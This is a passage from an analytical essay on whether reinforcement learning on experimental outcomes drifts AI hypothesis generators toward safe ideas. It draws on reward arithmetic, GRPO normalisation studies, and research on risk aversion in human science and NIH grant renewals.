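Foster and colleagues tried to get around this with a break-even calculation. They sorted whole papers into repeat projects, with nothing new in them, new projects, with at least one new link, and jump projects, with at least one new chemical. The expected return on a project is

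expected citations = probability of success × mean citations if it succeeds

Published repeat projects received an average of 8.38 citations, compared with 11.00 for new projects and 12.90 for jump projects. For a scientist who cares only about expected citations, a new project is therefore worth starting if it is at least 76% as likely to succeed as a repeat project, and a jump project if it is at least 65% as likely.

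Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed often enough to be the better choice for a scientist who wants citations. They concluded that such a scientist should usually play safe, and that the most plausible reason scientists take more risk is the hope of extraordinary recognition. This conclusion sounds right but is partly a guess, because they had no failure rates and could calculate only the success rate a risky project would need, not its actual rate.

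The calculation can still be used to check the running example, where bold hypotheses succeed one-sixteenth as often as safe ones. Bold hypotheses are the better choice on average only if a successful one is worth more than 16 times as much as a successful safe one, and in the example it is worth 40 times as much. In the chemical data, a published jump received about 1.5 times as many citations as a published repeat. If jumps succeeded one-sixteenth as often as repeats, they would receive about a tenth as many citations per attempt.

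Citations surely understate the value of the best work, since three years is a short time and a passing mention counts as much as heavy reliance. Some bold projects may well have benefits as large as the example assumes, but the evidence would have to come from something other than average citation counts.

### Unusual references and bold hypotheses

A paper with novel references doesn't necessarily contain a bold hypothesis. The valproic acid paper scores 6.89 whether people who knew both lines of research would have thought it likely or far-fetched that the drug blocked the enzyme. A paper that made a startling claim but cited only its field's usual journals would score 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that breakthroughs can also come from a new observation, a new instrument or the discovery of a species, none of which needs an unusual reference list.

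The score may also depend partly on how the research turned out, because authors finish their reference lists after they have their results. Three of the nine new pairs in the valproic acid paper come from one reference, a study of the drug's effect on brain tumour cells. The authors might have left it out if their experiments had failed. To exclude trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues also counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years. But this rule also excludes combinations that other scientists tried to follow up without success. They report that dropping the rule made no difference to their results.

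Citations measure how much attention papers get. Scientists cite papers they dispute as well as papers they rely on, and a mistaken paper can collect many citations. Some of the delay that Wang and colleagues found is therefore the time it takes for a result to reach readers in another field and for them to start using it. This part of the delay would not affect a generator whose reward comes directly from an experiment, because it does not have to wait for readers.

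Among papers with the same number of citations, highly novel ones had 26% higher odds of being cited by a paper that itself became a big hit. If those later papers depended on the earlier ones, some of the value of novel research arises only when other people build on it, so no test of the original hypothesis could have measured that value when it was run.

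## How the form of the reward decides between safe and bold

The citation studies are evidence only about premise 1 of the argument for drift. Premise 2 is that the reward captures less of a bold hypothesis's value than of a safe one's, and premise 3 is that training moves the generator toward whatever earns the most reward. Whether these two premises hold depends largely on developers' choices, so they can be tested with arithmetic on the running example. All the figures for the example are calculated from its invented numbers.

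### What each kind earns

A reward equal to the full value of each result favours bold hypotheses over safe ones by 2 to 0.8, but changing one feature of the reward can make it favour safe ones instead.

| Reward | Safe | Bold | Safe earns more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | 0.8 | 2 | never |
| 1 for success, 0 for failure | 0.8 | 0.05 | always |
| Full value, capped at 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | the cap is below 16 |
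| Square root of the value | 0.8 | 0.32 | the exponent is below about 0.75 |
| Full value, but the reward window catches one bold success in five | 0.8 | 0.4 | it catches fewer than two in five |
| Full value, minus 2 for each failure | 0.4 | 0.1 | the penalty is above 1.6 |

With a success-or-failure reward, safe hypotheses earn sixteen times as much as bold ones, however valuable a bold success would be. Such rewards are common in training on mathematics, where a program can check answers and no correct answer is more valuable than another.

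In the example, a cap on the reward does harm only if it is below 16. Some measures have a built-in cap, such as accuracy, which Si and colleagues used as a reward and which cannot exceed 100%. Taking the square root of large values has a similar effect to a cap but sets no maximum.

A penalty for failure falls mainly on bold hypotheses, because they fail 95% of the time and safe ones only 20%. Each point of penalty lowers the average reward by 0.95 for bold hypotheses and 0.2 for safe ones, so a penalty above 1.6 more than cancels the bold hypotheses' lead of 1.2. A fixed deduction for every test would leave that lead unchanged. A penalty can also be implicit. If a proposal to change nothing would earn 0.5, a reward of 0 for a failed test is in effect a penalty of 0.5.

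Two features of a reward can together push the bold kind's average below 0.8 even when neither does so alone. A cap at 20 leaves the bold kind with an average of 1, and a window that includes three quarters of its successes leaves it with 1.5. With both, the average is 0.75, so a developer who checked each feature separately would miss the problem.

### Rewards that lean toward bold ideas

Developers can push in the other direction by giving extra weight to high rewards. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents a method called TTT-Discover, which trains a model on the very problem it is trying to solve and cares about the best solution more than the average one. In place of the average reward it maximises what it calls an entropic objective. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes this out in full, and for a single starting point it is

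J = (1/β) × log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly high rewards count. When β is close to 0, J is close to the ordinary average. As β grows, J approaches the highest reward the model could get.

In the running example, this objective can make up for a cap on the reward. With a cap of 10 and β at 0.2, J is about 1.39 for the bold kind and 0.82 for the safe kind, even though the bold kind has the lower average reward (0.5 against 0.8). But under a success-or-failure reward, the safe kind has the higher J at every positive β, because a result worth 40 earns the same reward as a result worth 1.

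*CURIO* (2026) notes that a larger β, which puts more weight on high rewards, may reduce exploration of directions that score poorly now but are promising. A bold research programme whose first experiments fail would be one example. The objective therefore favours just one kind of bold idea, the kind with a small chance of a large reward now.

### Scores within a batch

Premise 3 assumes that training follows the average reward. Group-relative training (GRPO) instead follows the average advantage (score for short), which can push the model in the opposite direction.

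GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes training a language model on mathematics problems. The standard method at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids the second model by comparing each answer with the others in its group, which contained 64 answers in that paper.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation removes the size of a lone success. Suppose one idea in a batch of 16 earns R and the other 15 earn 0. The mean is R/16 and the standard deviation is R × √15/16, so the score of the success is

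(R − R/16) ÷ (R × √15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

R cancels out, so the idea scores 3.9 whether it is worth 2 or 200. Without the division, it would score about 1.9 if it were worth 2 and 187.5 if it were worth 200.

The entropic objective can also be insensitive to how valuable a success is. TTT-Discover chooses β separately for each group so that the weights on the group's members always differ from equal weights by a fixed amount. In a group of 16, a lone success therefore gets about 49% of the total weight, whatever its value.

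In a batch of one safe and one bold idea, for example, the better idea scores +1 after the division and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. An idea's average score therefore depends only on how often it does better or worse than the other. The safe idea does better in 76% of such batches and the bold one in 5%, and in the remaining 19% both fail and score 0. This gives the bold idea an average score of −0.71, even though it earns 1.2 more on average than the safe one.

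Larger batches reduce the effect but don't remove it. In a batch of 8 safe and 8 bold ideas, with a reward equal to full value, a bold idea scores +0.6 on average without the division and about −0.46 with it.

| Batches of 8 safe and 8 bold ideas | Share of batches | Typical standard deviation | Bold idea's average score, undivided | Bold idea's average score, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bold success | 66% | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.82 |
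| At least one bold success | 34% | 10 | +2.57 | +0.24 |
| All batches | 100% | | +0.60 | −0.46 |

In a batch without a bold success, every reward is 0 or 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the bold ideas' negative scores. A bold success raises the standard deviation to about 10, so dividing by it cuts the bold ideas' positive scores to a tenth.

Training can therefore drift toward safe ideas even when the reward itself favours bold ones, and premises 2 and 3 are both false.

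The bias against bold ideas shrinks as the batch grows. If half the ideas are bold, their average divided score is −0.27 in a batch of 32, −0.07 in a batch of 64, and slightly above zero in a batch of 128. Si and colleagues used batches of 128 and 256, which would be large enough to remove the bias in this example.

That holds only while bold ideas are plentiful. When a quarter of the ideas in a batch of 128 are bold, the bold ideas' average score is already slightly negative (−0.05), and when only 12 are bold, it is about −0.52. The same batch size can push a generator further toward boldness or further toward safety, depending on how many bold ideas it starts with. Once bold ideas are in the minority, each update makes them rarer and the next push against them stronger.

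### Studies of the division

Researchers who object to dividing by the standard deviation are mostly concerned with a different problem. When nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so the division enlarges the scores and gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division.

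It is easy to overstate this bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes GRPO as giving the most weight to questions that are almost decided and very little to evenly split ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact size of the update when rewards are 1 or 0. With the division, it is proportional to the group's standard deviation, and without the division to the square of the standard deviation. For a group of eight answers, that gives

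| Right answers out of 8 | Update with division | Update without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 (or none) | 0 | 0 |

An evenly split group produces the largest update either way. The division only narrows the gap between it and a group with one success.

The division helps with such rare successes. Bay and Yearick trained a simple model on 6,000 simulated questions, and GRPO improved its success rate on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division makes the score of a lone success nearly three times smaller in a group of 8, and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. *DisCO* (2025) finds that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias, because it gives a question with success rate p a weight of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the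 time and about 0.05 for one it gets right 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick describe the same method as weighting all questions equally. The two descriptions are compatible, because an update that maximises plain accuracy does little where success is rare.

These results seem to contradict the running example, in which the division hurts the rare kind. The effect depends on which ideas share a batch and what the reward measures. When every idea in a batch addresses the same hard problem and a success counts as 1, the division gives the rare success more weight. When safe and bold ideas share a batch and the reward measures their value, the division gives the large success less weight and the small ones more. In a batch of 16, the division increases the weight of a lone success if it is worth less than about 4.1 and reduces it if it is worth more.

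Hypothesis generators will often be in the second situation. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, for instance, every idea in a batch answered the same open-ended prompt. A developer could instead request bold and safe ideas with different prompts and score each group separately. The division would then no longer weigh one kind against the other, but training would also stop adjusting the mix of bold and safe ideas, so the developer would have to choose it.

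Checking a mathematics answer gives the same result every time, but a good scientific prediction can fail by chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested GRPO on such uncertain outcomes by training a language model with 4 billion parameters to state the probability that disturbing a given gene, for example by switching it off, would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the real experimental result, which is highest on average when the forecast is honest.

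GRPO made the model badly overconfident. Its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 29 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 points for GRPO without the division and for two other methods. The effect was stronger in a simulation with known probabilities, where the model ended up giving 1%, the lowest available probability, to every type of event that happened less than half the time, and 99% to every type that happened more than half the time.

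For example, suppose an event has a 75% chance and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The 70% forecast is better and earns the higher average reward. The 90% forecast earns 0.25 more than the 70% forecast when the event happens, but 1.10 less when it doesn't. The division makes these two gaps the same size, so the 90% forecast scores +1 three times out of four and −1 once, and training reinforces it.

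The same mechanism biases training against bold ideas in the running example. In both cases the standard deviation is smaller for the usual result than for the unusual one, so dividing by it exaggerates the usual result. Bereket and Leskovec's model made forecasts rather than proposing hypotheses, so their experiment confirms the mechanism but does not show drift toward safe ideas. It is still the closest test so far of how the division affects rewards from real experiments, and removing the division alone fixed the problem.

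Without it, a lone bold success worth 40 in a batch of 16 would score 37.5, and one lucky result could change the generator a lot. Dividing every score by the same constant, chosen once for all of training, would keep the scores manageable without changing which kind of idea is favored.

Small groups also understate rare successes for a separate reason. If a kind of idea succeeds 5% of the time, a success should score about 4.4 after the division, as it would in a very large group. A lone success in a group of eight scores only 2.6, because the success rate appears to be 12.5%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in groups with both successes and failures, successes are always underrated when the success rate is below 1/n, where n is the number of answers in the group, and that the division does not correct this. Averaged over all groups,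 including those with no success, the undivided scores have no such error. Bay and Yearick estimate that a group needs 11 answers at a success rate of 50%, and 69 at a success rate of 5%, for the average update to reach 95% of its full size.

### Ideas that drop out of the batch

A generator that has drifted toward safe ideas might drift back if it still occasionally proposes a bold one and gets a large reward for it. But it can't be rewarded for a kind of idea it no longer proposes. More generally, *MInTRL* (2026) states that with a limited number of samples, training behaves as though rewards existed only for the outputs the model samples.

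Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let μ be the chance that a sampled answer is right, and τ the chance that it is right in some particular rare way. The chance that a batch of N answers has mixed results, so that the model learns something, but contains no example of the rare kind is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

In the running example, the rare kind is a bold success. With 16 ideas per batch, the formula gives 67% when half of the generator's proposals are bold, 92% when a tenth are, and 97% when one in a hundred is. As bold ideas become rarer, more of the generator's training comes from batches with no bold success.

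Making the successful ideas in a batch more likely can make good ideas outside it less likely, because a generator's probabilities have to add up to 1. Plyusov and colleagues show that right answers outside the batch can lose probability even while the total probability of a right answer rises. They simulated a model that chose among 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them right. The total rose at every batch size they tried, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the right answers. Very small batches avoided this because their results were often all the same, which gave the model nothing to learn from. Very large batches avoided it because they included the rare right answers.

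Plyusov and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the update from any group in which many answers are right. With groups of eight, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 70.3% of mathematics problems at least once in 256 attempts, up from 64.1% without the remedy. It would do less for the running example, because the adjustment depends on how many ideas succeed and not on their value, and batches with and without a bold success have similar numbers of successes. With the simplest version of the remedy, the average score of a bold idea in the batch of 16 would rise from −0.46 to about −0.28, which still favours safe ideas.

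Large trained models show the same loss on a smaller scale. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to thousands of attempts at every question. After training, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions it had never solved before, but no longer solved 175 that it previously had. On puzzles about counting legs, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved only 30% of them, while the untrained model solved 40%.

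Wu and colleagues point out that a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the lost solutions are still possible but too unlikely to turn up. The losses were small for some models, and two with 14 billion parameters could still solve about 99% of the questions they had been able to solve before. These questions had known answers, and losing one route to a solution matters little if another remains. A hypothesis generator that lost a line of research might have no substitute for it.

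*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) suggests that such losses may be easier to reverse than they look. It examined models trained on arithmetic problems with several valid solutions. Training had made the models less likely to begin an alternative solution, with the largest single drop at the first number they chose, but had not damaged their ability to carry it out. If hypothesis generators behave similarly, one that had drifted toward safe ideas could still develop a bold one when a scientist supplied the opening. The training process would also have to supply such openings before it could reward bold ideas.

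It is unclear how permanent the loss is. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a graph puzzle that the starting model never solved. The model learned nothing with any of them, including one designed to improve the best of several attempts, and training about five times longer with two of the methods made no difference. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), by contrast, a model failed 3,795 problems in all eight attempts at the start but solved about 65% of them at some later point in training.

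Part of that 65% can be explained without learning, because each problem got more attempts as training went on. An answer with a 5% chance per attempt fails to appear in eight attempts about two thirds of the time, but a few more rounds will usually produce it. A model can also learn skills from the problems it solves and apply them to those it hasn't solved. Bold hypotheses could return this way if they need the same skills as the safe ones the generator still proposes. But if a bold idea depends on an approach that none of the rewarded ideas use, training on those ideas does not make the generator more likely to try it again.

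## Why researchers rewarded for results play safe, and what carries over to machines

Researchers get jobs, grants and prestige mainly for the results they publish, and very little for projects that fail. If this outcome-based reward makes them play safe, it might do the same to a hypothesis generator. But some reasons for human caution, such as the need to keep a job, have no obvious counterpart in a language model, so whether the comparison holds depends on why researchers play safe.

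### When failure looks like idleness

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on what reviewers believe, unlike their earlier model of peer review. Each researcher chooses how much risk to take and how much effort to make, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Risk is the chance that a project yields nothing publishable even with full effort. Effort is costly to the researcher, but a risky project is no harder work than a safe one. The scientific community hands out the rewards, and it sees only the results. Caution then follows in a few steps:

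1. If the community gave everyone the same reward whatever they produced, nobody would have a reason to work hard.
2. A publishable result therefore has to earn more than a failure.
3. Risky projects fail more often, so this premium for publishing discourages them.
4. The community could make risky projects attractive again by paying far more for major discoveries, but researchers' incomes would then depend heavily on luck, which they dislike.
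5. Researchers therefore prefer a compromise, with more even rewards and less risk than would be best for science.

Colleagues who see only that a project failed can't tell whether the researcher took a risk or didn't work hard. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of a publishable result is effort × (1 − risk). A researcher who works at full effort on a project with a risk of 0.5 therefore fails half the time, and so does one who works at half effort on a project with no risk.

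Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example in which publishable results are worth more on average when the project was riskier. Average output per researcher is effort × risk × (1 − risk), which peaks at 0.25 with full effort and a risk of 0.5. Total rewards equal total output. A reward of w gives a researcher satisfaction of √w, so each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before, and effort reduces satisfaction by 0.1 × effort². Under the rewards that researchers would choose for themselves, output is about 0.203, roughly a fifth below the maximum. Solving the example's equations gives a risk of about 0.37 and an effort of about 0.87 under those rewards.

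The same equations also give the rewards. The table compares these with the rewards a hypothetical planner would set if they prioritized scientific output over researchers' satisfaction.

| Result of the project | Reward that researchers prefer | Reward that the planner would set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing publishable | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Publishable but worth almost nothing | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Worth 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
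| Worth 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Worth 2 | 1.58 | 3.10 |

Under the researchers' scheme, publishing something nearly worthless doubles a person's reward. The planner gives no extra reward for that, but rewards a result worth 2 about twice as much as the researchers would. Researchers are less satisfied under the planner, averaging about 0.26 after effort is subtracted, compared with 0.34 under their own scheme. Gross and Bergstrom argue that science couldn't have such a planner, because only specialists can judge what a discovery is worth, so the planner would have to rely on the researchers' own opinions.

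The distortion disappears if the community can observe effort. It can then give everyone who works hard the same reward, 0.25 in the example, whether or not the project succeeds. Since failure doesn't reduce their reward, researchers have no reason to avoid risk, and they take the amount that is best for science. This works even when nobody else can see how risky a project is.

It also vanishes if researchers don't mind an uncertain income. If they value rewards at face value, without the square root, and each receives the full value of whatever they discover, they choose full effort and a risk of 0.5. This gives the maximum output of 0.25, even though both choices are hidden. With the square root, they choose a risk of one third under the same payment, and output is 0.222. Hidden effort therefore causes trouble here only when researchers also dislike uncertain income.

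Gross and Bergstrom could prove that researchers take too little risk only in the simplest version of their model, where effort affects whether a result is publishable but not how valuable it is. A numerical example of a richer version gave the same result, and they consider exceptions far-fetched, though they can't rule them out. Each researcher in the model attempts just one project, whereas real researchers can combine a risky project with a safe one. The model fits individuals and small teams best because it assumes that others can't see how much effort a researcher puts in, and the effort behind a space mission is visible to everyone.

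Many funders are criticized for asking for bold proposals and then wanting evidence of past productivity, which punishes researchers whose last bold project failed. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that this may be a sensible compromise when funders can check only researchers' outputs. They also discuss Registered Reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study based on its design. This protects researchers against a null result, but peers must approve the study before it begins, which may count against ideas that depart from the mainstream.

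### Laboratories that spread through their students

Researchers in Gross and Bergstrom's model play safe because they respond to rewards. O'Connor shows that a field could become more conservative even if no individual ever changed strategy, because some kinds of laboratory place more students than others. Her simulation has 100 laboratories, each permanently safe or permanently risky, with even odds of either at the start. Each round has two stages:

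1. Every laboratory attempts research, and successes add to its credit. A safe laboratory succeeds 80% of the time and earns 1 credit. A risky one succeeds less often but earns more.
2. The program draws a random sample of laboratories and closes the oldest. It then draws another sample of the same size, and the laboratory with the most credit in it founds a new one of the same type, as when a successful professor's student gets a job.

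In the runs most comparable to the running example, risky laboratories succeeded about 5% of the time on average. Nearly a third could never succeed, and the best succeeded 18% of the time.

Risky and safe laboratories took over equally often when a risky success earned 10 credits, even though risky laboratories then averaged only about 0.5 credits per round and safe ones averaged 0.8. Risky laboratories would have needed about 16 credits per success to match the safe average. At nearly 16 credits, they took over every time.

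The average for risky laboratories is misleading because only laboratories with a lot of credit start new ones. At 10 credits per success, about 29% of risky laboratories have a success rate high enough to out-earn a safe one. The others lower the average, but they would have placed few students anyway, so how badly they failed makes no difference to the next generation.

Fiercer competition favoured risky laboratories in O'Connor's model. She varied the size of the samples while holding a risky success at 5 credits, which gives risky laboratories an average of only about 0.25 credits. In larger samples, a laboratory needed a better record to win, and risky laboratories took over more often. This seems to contradict the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that competition for posts makes science more conservative. Both could be right, since competition might make each researcher more careful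 while still favouring the students of the few who took risks and succeeded. O'Connor also warns that her model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly.

The advantage of risky laboratories shrinks if students can't repeat their supervisors' success. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build a similar model, but a student of Einstein probably won't match his discoveries. O'Connor varied the probability that a new risky laboratory inherits its parent's success rate instead of drawing one at random. With risky successes worth 7 credits, safe laboratories usually took over when inheritance was unlikely, and risky ones did better as inheritance became more likely.

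Risky science can spread without inheritance of success, but risky laboratories then need a larger payoff to win. In the runs where the two types drew level at 10 credits, there was no inheritance.

When students inherit success rates, the risky laboratories that multiply are those that succeed unusually often, so the risky science that survives becomes less risky over time.

O'Connor presents the simulation as a demonstration of what could happen. She doesn't estimate how much of the conservatism in any real field comes from this process, and the inheritance of success is hard to measure.

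### What happens to risky grants

Grant records show whether researchers are penalized for taking risks. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied R01 grants, the main way the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports independent biomedical laboratories. When an R01 runs out, its holder can apply for another cycle, and a panel of experts scores the application. Azoulay and Greenblatt followed 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, of which the NIH renewed 45.2%.

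Nobody has an agreed measure of scientific risk, so they used four, each based on the papers that a grant had produced:

- Extreme tail outcomes is the gap between the citation ranks of the grant's most and least cited papers.
- Disruption is high if later papers cite one of the grant's papers without also citing the work it drew on.
- Pivoting is the share of topic combinations that are new to the researcher, compared with the previous five years.
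- Standing out is the share of topic combinations that no other funded researcher under the same review panel was proposing to study that year.

The table shows the percentage-point difference in renewal rates between each extreme group, the safest tenth and the riskiest tenth of grants, and the grants in between. The comparison adjusts for the researcher's age, citations and earlier funding, and for the institution, the panel and the year.

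| Measure of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

On every measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest grants less often than the safest. More than half of each gap, and about four fifths for disruption, comes from the safest tenth being renewed more often than average grants. Renewal therefore appears to favour very safe work at least as much as it punishes very risky work. The most disruptive grants were also renewed more often than those just below them in disruption.

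Risk and novelty had opposite effects on grant renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by topic combinations that had only recently appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature, and grants with more of them had higher renewal rates. The increase was about as large as the decrease associated with risk. This supports treating risk and novelty as separate properties, and it means citation studies of novel papers can't replace studies of risk.

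A funder might be right to renew risky grants less often if those grants produce less. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for signs that the penalty was excessive. Among grants the NIH did renew, later patents cited work from the riskier ones more, as one would expect if those grants had to meet a higher standard for renewal. But for extreme tail outcomes, the association reversed after they adjusted for the first cycle's productivity. The penalty was also mostly larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. Panels know least about new investigators, so their bold projects are harder to assess, and Azoulay and Greenblatt think funders have most to lose by penalising risk in this group.

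All these figures are associations. They come from the February 2025 version of the study, which was still a working paper with revisions requested in March 2026, according to Azoulay's *Curriculum Vitæ*. The records don't show who applied for renewal, so some researchers whose grants ended may not have applied. The measures also depend partly on how the work turned out. A grant whose papers were all well cited counts as safe on the measure of extreme tail outcomes, so some of that gap could reflect panels' preference for consistently good work. The gaps persisted, though some shrank, when Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the number and quality of the papers.

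In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt now define risk-taking as a choice made in advance to put effort into a project whose possible outcomes are more spread out or less well understood than those of the alternatives. This definition fits pivoting and standing out better than extreme tail outcomes, because researchers don't choose how often others cite their papers. The main finding is the same, but they now say only that the penalty "tends to be" sharper for more novel research.

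The records also leave out applicants who never got a first grant. Azoulay (2023) proposed that the NIH use its files on all applications to check whether the penalty also exists at the first-grant stage, and that it run randomised trials of changes to peer review. Azoulay and Greenblatt expect the full penalty to be larger than their estimates, because the projects they could observe had already passed one review panel.

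A renewal panel judges a plan for future work, but it also sees the results of the last cycle. The study is therefore evidence that a system based partly on results can favour safe work, but it can't separate the effect of the results from that of the panel's opinions.

Larger, longer funding with fewer constraints seems to go with bolder research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared leading biomedical scientists who had such funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with a matched sample of scientists funded by the NIH. The Howard Hughes scientists produced more papers that were highly cited and more that were poorly cited, and they changed the direction of their research more often. But Myers and Tham point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) that it is difficult to say which feature of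 the awards made the difference, or whether other scientists would respond in the same way.

Myers and Tham tried to isolate two of those features, the amount of money and its duration. They surveyed professors at large American research universities and asked them to imagine receiving a grant of a randomly chosen size and length. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue riskier projects, but only if they had tenure. A longer grant would not protect professors without tenure from losing their jobs. Both groups said longer grants would make them worry less about speed.

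Realistic changes to a grant, of about 15% to 30%, altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. On average, the professors would give up about $50,000 of a grant for an extra year. They were answering a hypothetical question and might behave differently with real money, but their answers give little support to the idea that longer grants alone would make science much bolder.

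Short grants can still encourage researchers to hurry. Researchers often use the NIH's R21, a smaller award, to prepare an application for an R01. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) argue that this use gives them a strong incentive to publish something quickly, and that the award is too small and short to encourage risky work.

How panels combine opinions may matter too. In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Richard Carson, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jeffrey Shrader note that funders typically average the reviewers' scores. Novel ideas rarely get high scores from everyone, so averaging works against them even if some reviewers are enthusiastic.

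### Which causes apply to a generator

None of these studies is about machines. We can only infer which causes of playing safe also apply to a hypothesis generator, based on how those causes work in people and how training works. No experiment has tested this inference.

A generator doesn't depend on its rewards for a living, so if it is rewarded with the full value of each result, only the size and frequency of the rewards matter, not the risk of a long run of failures. In Gross and Bergstrom's example, removing researchers' dislike of uncertain income was enough to bring them back to the best level of risk. But developers can accidentally reintroduce the problem. In the same example, a reward equal to the square root of a result's value would push a generator toward a risk of one third, the same level chosen by researchers who were paid the full value but valued each extra unit less than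 the last.

The problem of hidden effort should not carry over to machines either, because developers can log how much text a generator writes, what it reads and how much computing time it uses. A generator also has no leisure to give up, so it needs no extra reward for working. If developers do penalize long answers or heavy computation, they set the penalty themselves and can see what the generator did.

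But a generator learns nothing from a batch of identical rewards, so it can't be trained with Gross and Bergstrom's remedy for cases where effort is visible, which is to give the same reward whatever the result. Their model assumes that researchers already know which project is most productive, so researchers on a flat salary can choose it. A generator has to find that out from the rewards. Its developers therefore can't protect it from the consequences of failure as a funder can protect a scientist, and the form of the reward still matters.

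Developers, unlike the scientific community, can set rewards as the imaginary planner would, with nothing extra for a trivial success and a great deal for a major one. The generator has no say in whether the scheme is made gentler. Developers would still need to judge which results are major. Specialists' opinions are one source for that judgment, so the difficulty that Gross and Bergstrom raise about the planner at least partly remains.

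Something like the premium for publishing can persist in automated experiments. Si and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to code that failed to run, which encourages working code but also discourages ambitious ideas if they are harder to program. A crash is as ambiguous as an unpublishable result, but a developer has better options than a hiring committee. The developer can read the error message, have another system write the code again, or leave the crashed idea out of the update.

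Deadlines carry over to machines if developers impose them. Rewarding a generator only for results that arrive within a short window has the same effect as a grant that runs out before the results come in. Myers and Tham's finding about tenure suggests that a longer horizon helps people only once their jobs are secure. A generator has no job to lose, so lengthening its reward window might help it more than a longer grant helps a professor, though it would also slow training.

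The bias that comes from averaging reviewers' scores disappears when the reward depends on a measured result, because no committee has to vote. It returns if developers average the opinions of several judges, human or machine, as they might when real results would take years.

Human caution can also reach a generator indirectly, because language models learn from papers that researchers wrote under the pressures described above. A model may therefore propose mostly safe hypotheses before any training on outcomes begins. That would matter in the running example, where dividing by the batch's standard deviation counts more heavily against bold ideas when they are already rare. The people who choose the reward and pay for the tests also have careers to consider, and a team that needs to show steady progress may prefer a reward that produces it.

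O'Connor's model has no incentives, so its causes could still apply to a machine with no livelihood to protect. It is also the closest of these models to training, since both copy what has done well. In her simulation, though, only the laboratory with the most credit in the sample founds another, which is why risky laboratories could spread with a lower average. Ordinary training responds to every result in the batch, including the many failures. If a reward misses three quarters of the value of bold hypotheses, for example, they earn 0.5 on average against 0.8 for safe ones. Risky and safe laboratories were level at those averages in O'Connor's simulation, but training that follows the average would favour the safe hypotheses. Bold work could therefore lose, in training, the advantage that competition gives it.

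The condition about inheritance may well carry over to machines. An update makes proposals like the successful one more likely, so it helps most when similar proposals also succeed. Proposals similar to a safe success tend to do so. If a small change to a training recipe improves one model, the same change has a fair chance of improving the next one, so the generator has in effect learned a method it can reuse.

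The lessons of a bold success may be harder to reuse than those of a safe one. If a generator had proposed that valproic acid blocks an enzyme that silences genes, a large reward would make it more likely to connect other psychiatric drugs with other enzymes of that kind. Most of those connections would presumably be wrong. Learning to notice promising links between distant fields would be more useful, but the reward doesn't indicate which part of the reasoning led to the success. Bold successes are also scarce, so the generator has few to learn from.

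How easily a generator can repeat a success depends on whether the task changes. When it faces the same problem at every step, as in the experiments by Si and colleagues, it can propose a winning idea again and collect the same reward, however bold the idea was at first, so success is fully inheritable. The generator may then keep repeating the idea, which soon stops being bold, much as the surviving risky laboratories became less risky in O'Connor's simulation. When each task is new, the generator needs a skill that works on problems it hasn't seen, and it may not learn one from a single lucky conjecture.

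A complete lack of inheritance wouldn't by itself make a generator play safe. In the running example, bold hypotheses that never improve still earn more on average than safe ones, unless something else reduces their reward. But if a generator could learn from its successes and raise the success rate of bold hypotheses from 5% to 10%, their average reward would double from 2 to 4. Safe hypotheses already succeed 80% of the time, so their average can only rise from 0.8 to 1 unless their successes also become more valuable. Without inheritance, bold work can't improve in this way, so a smaller cut to its reward would be enough to make safe work more rewarding.

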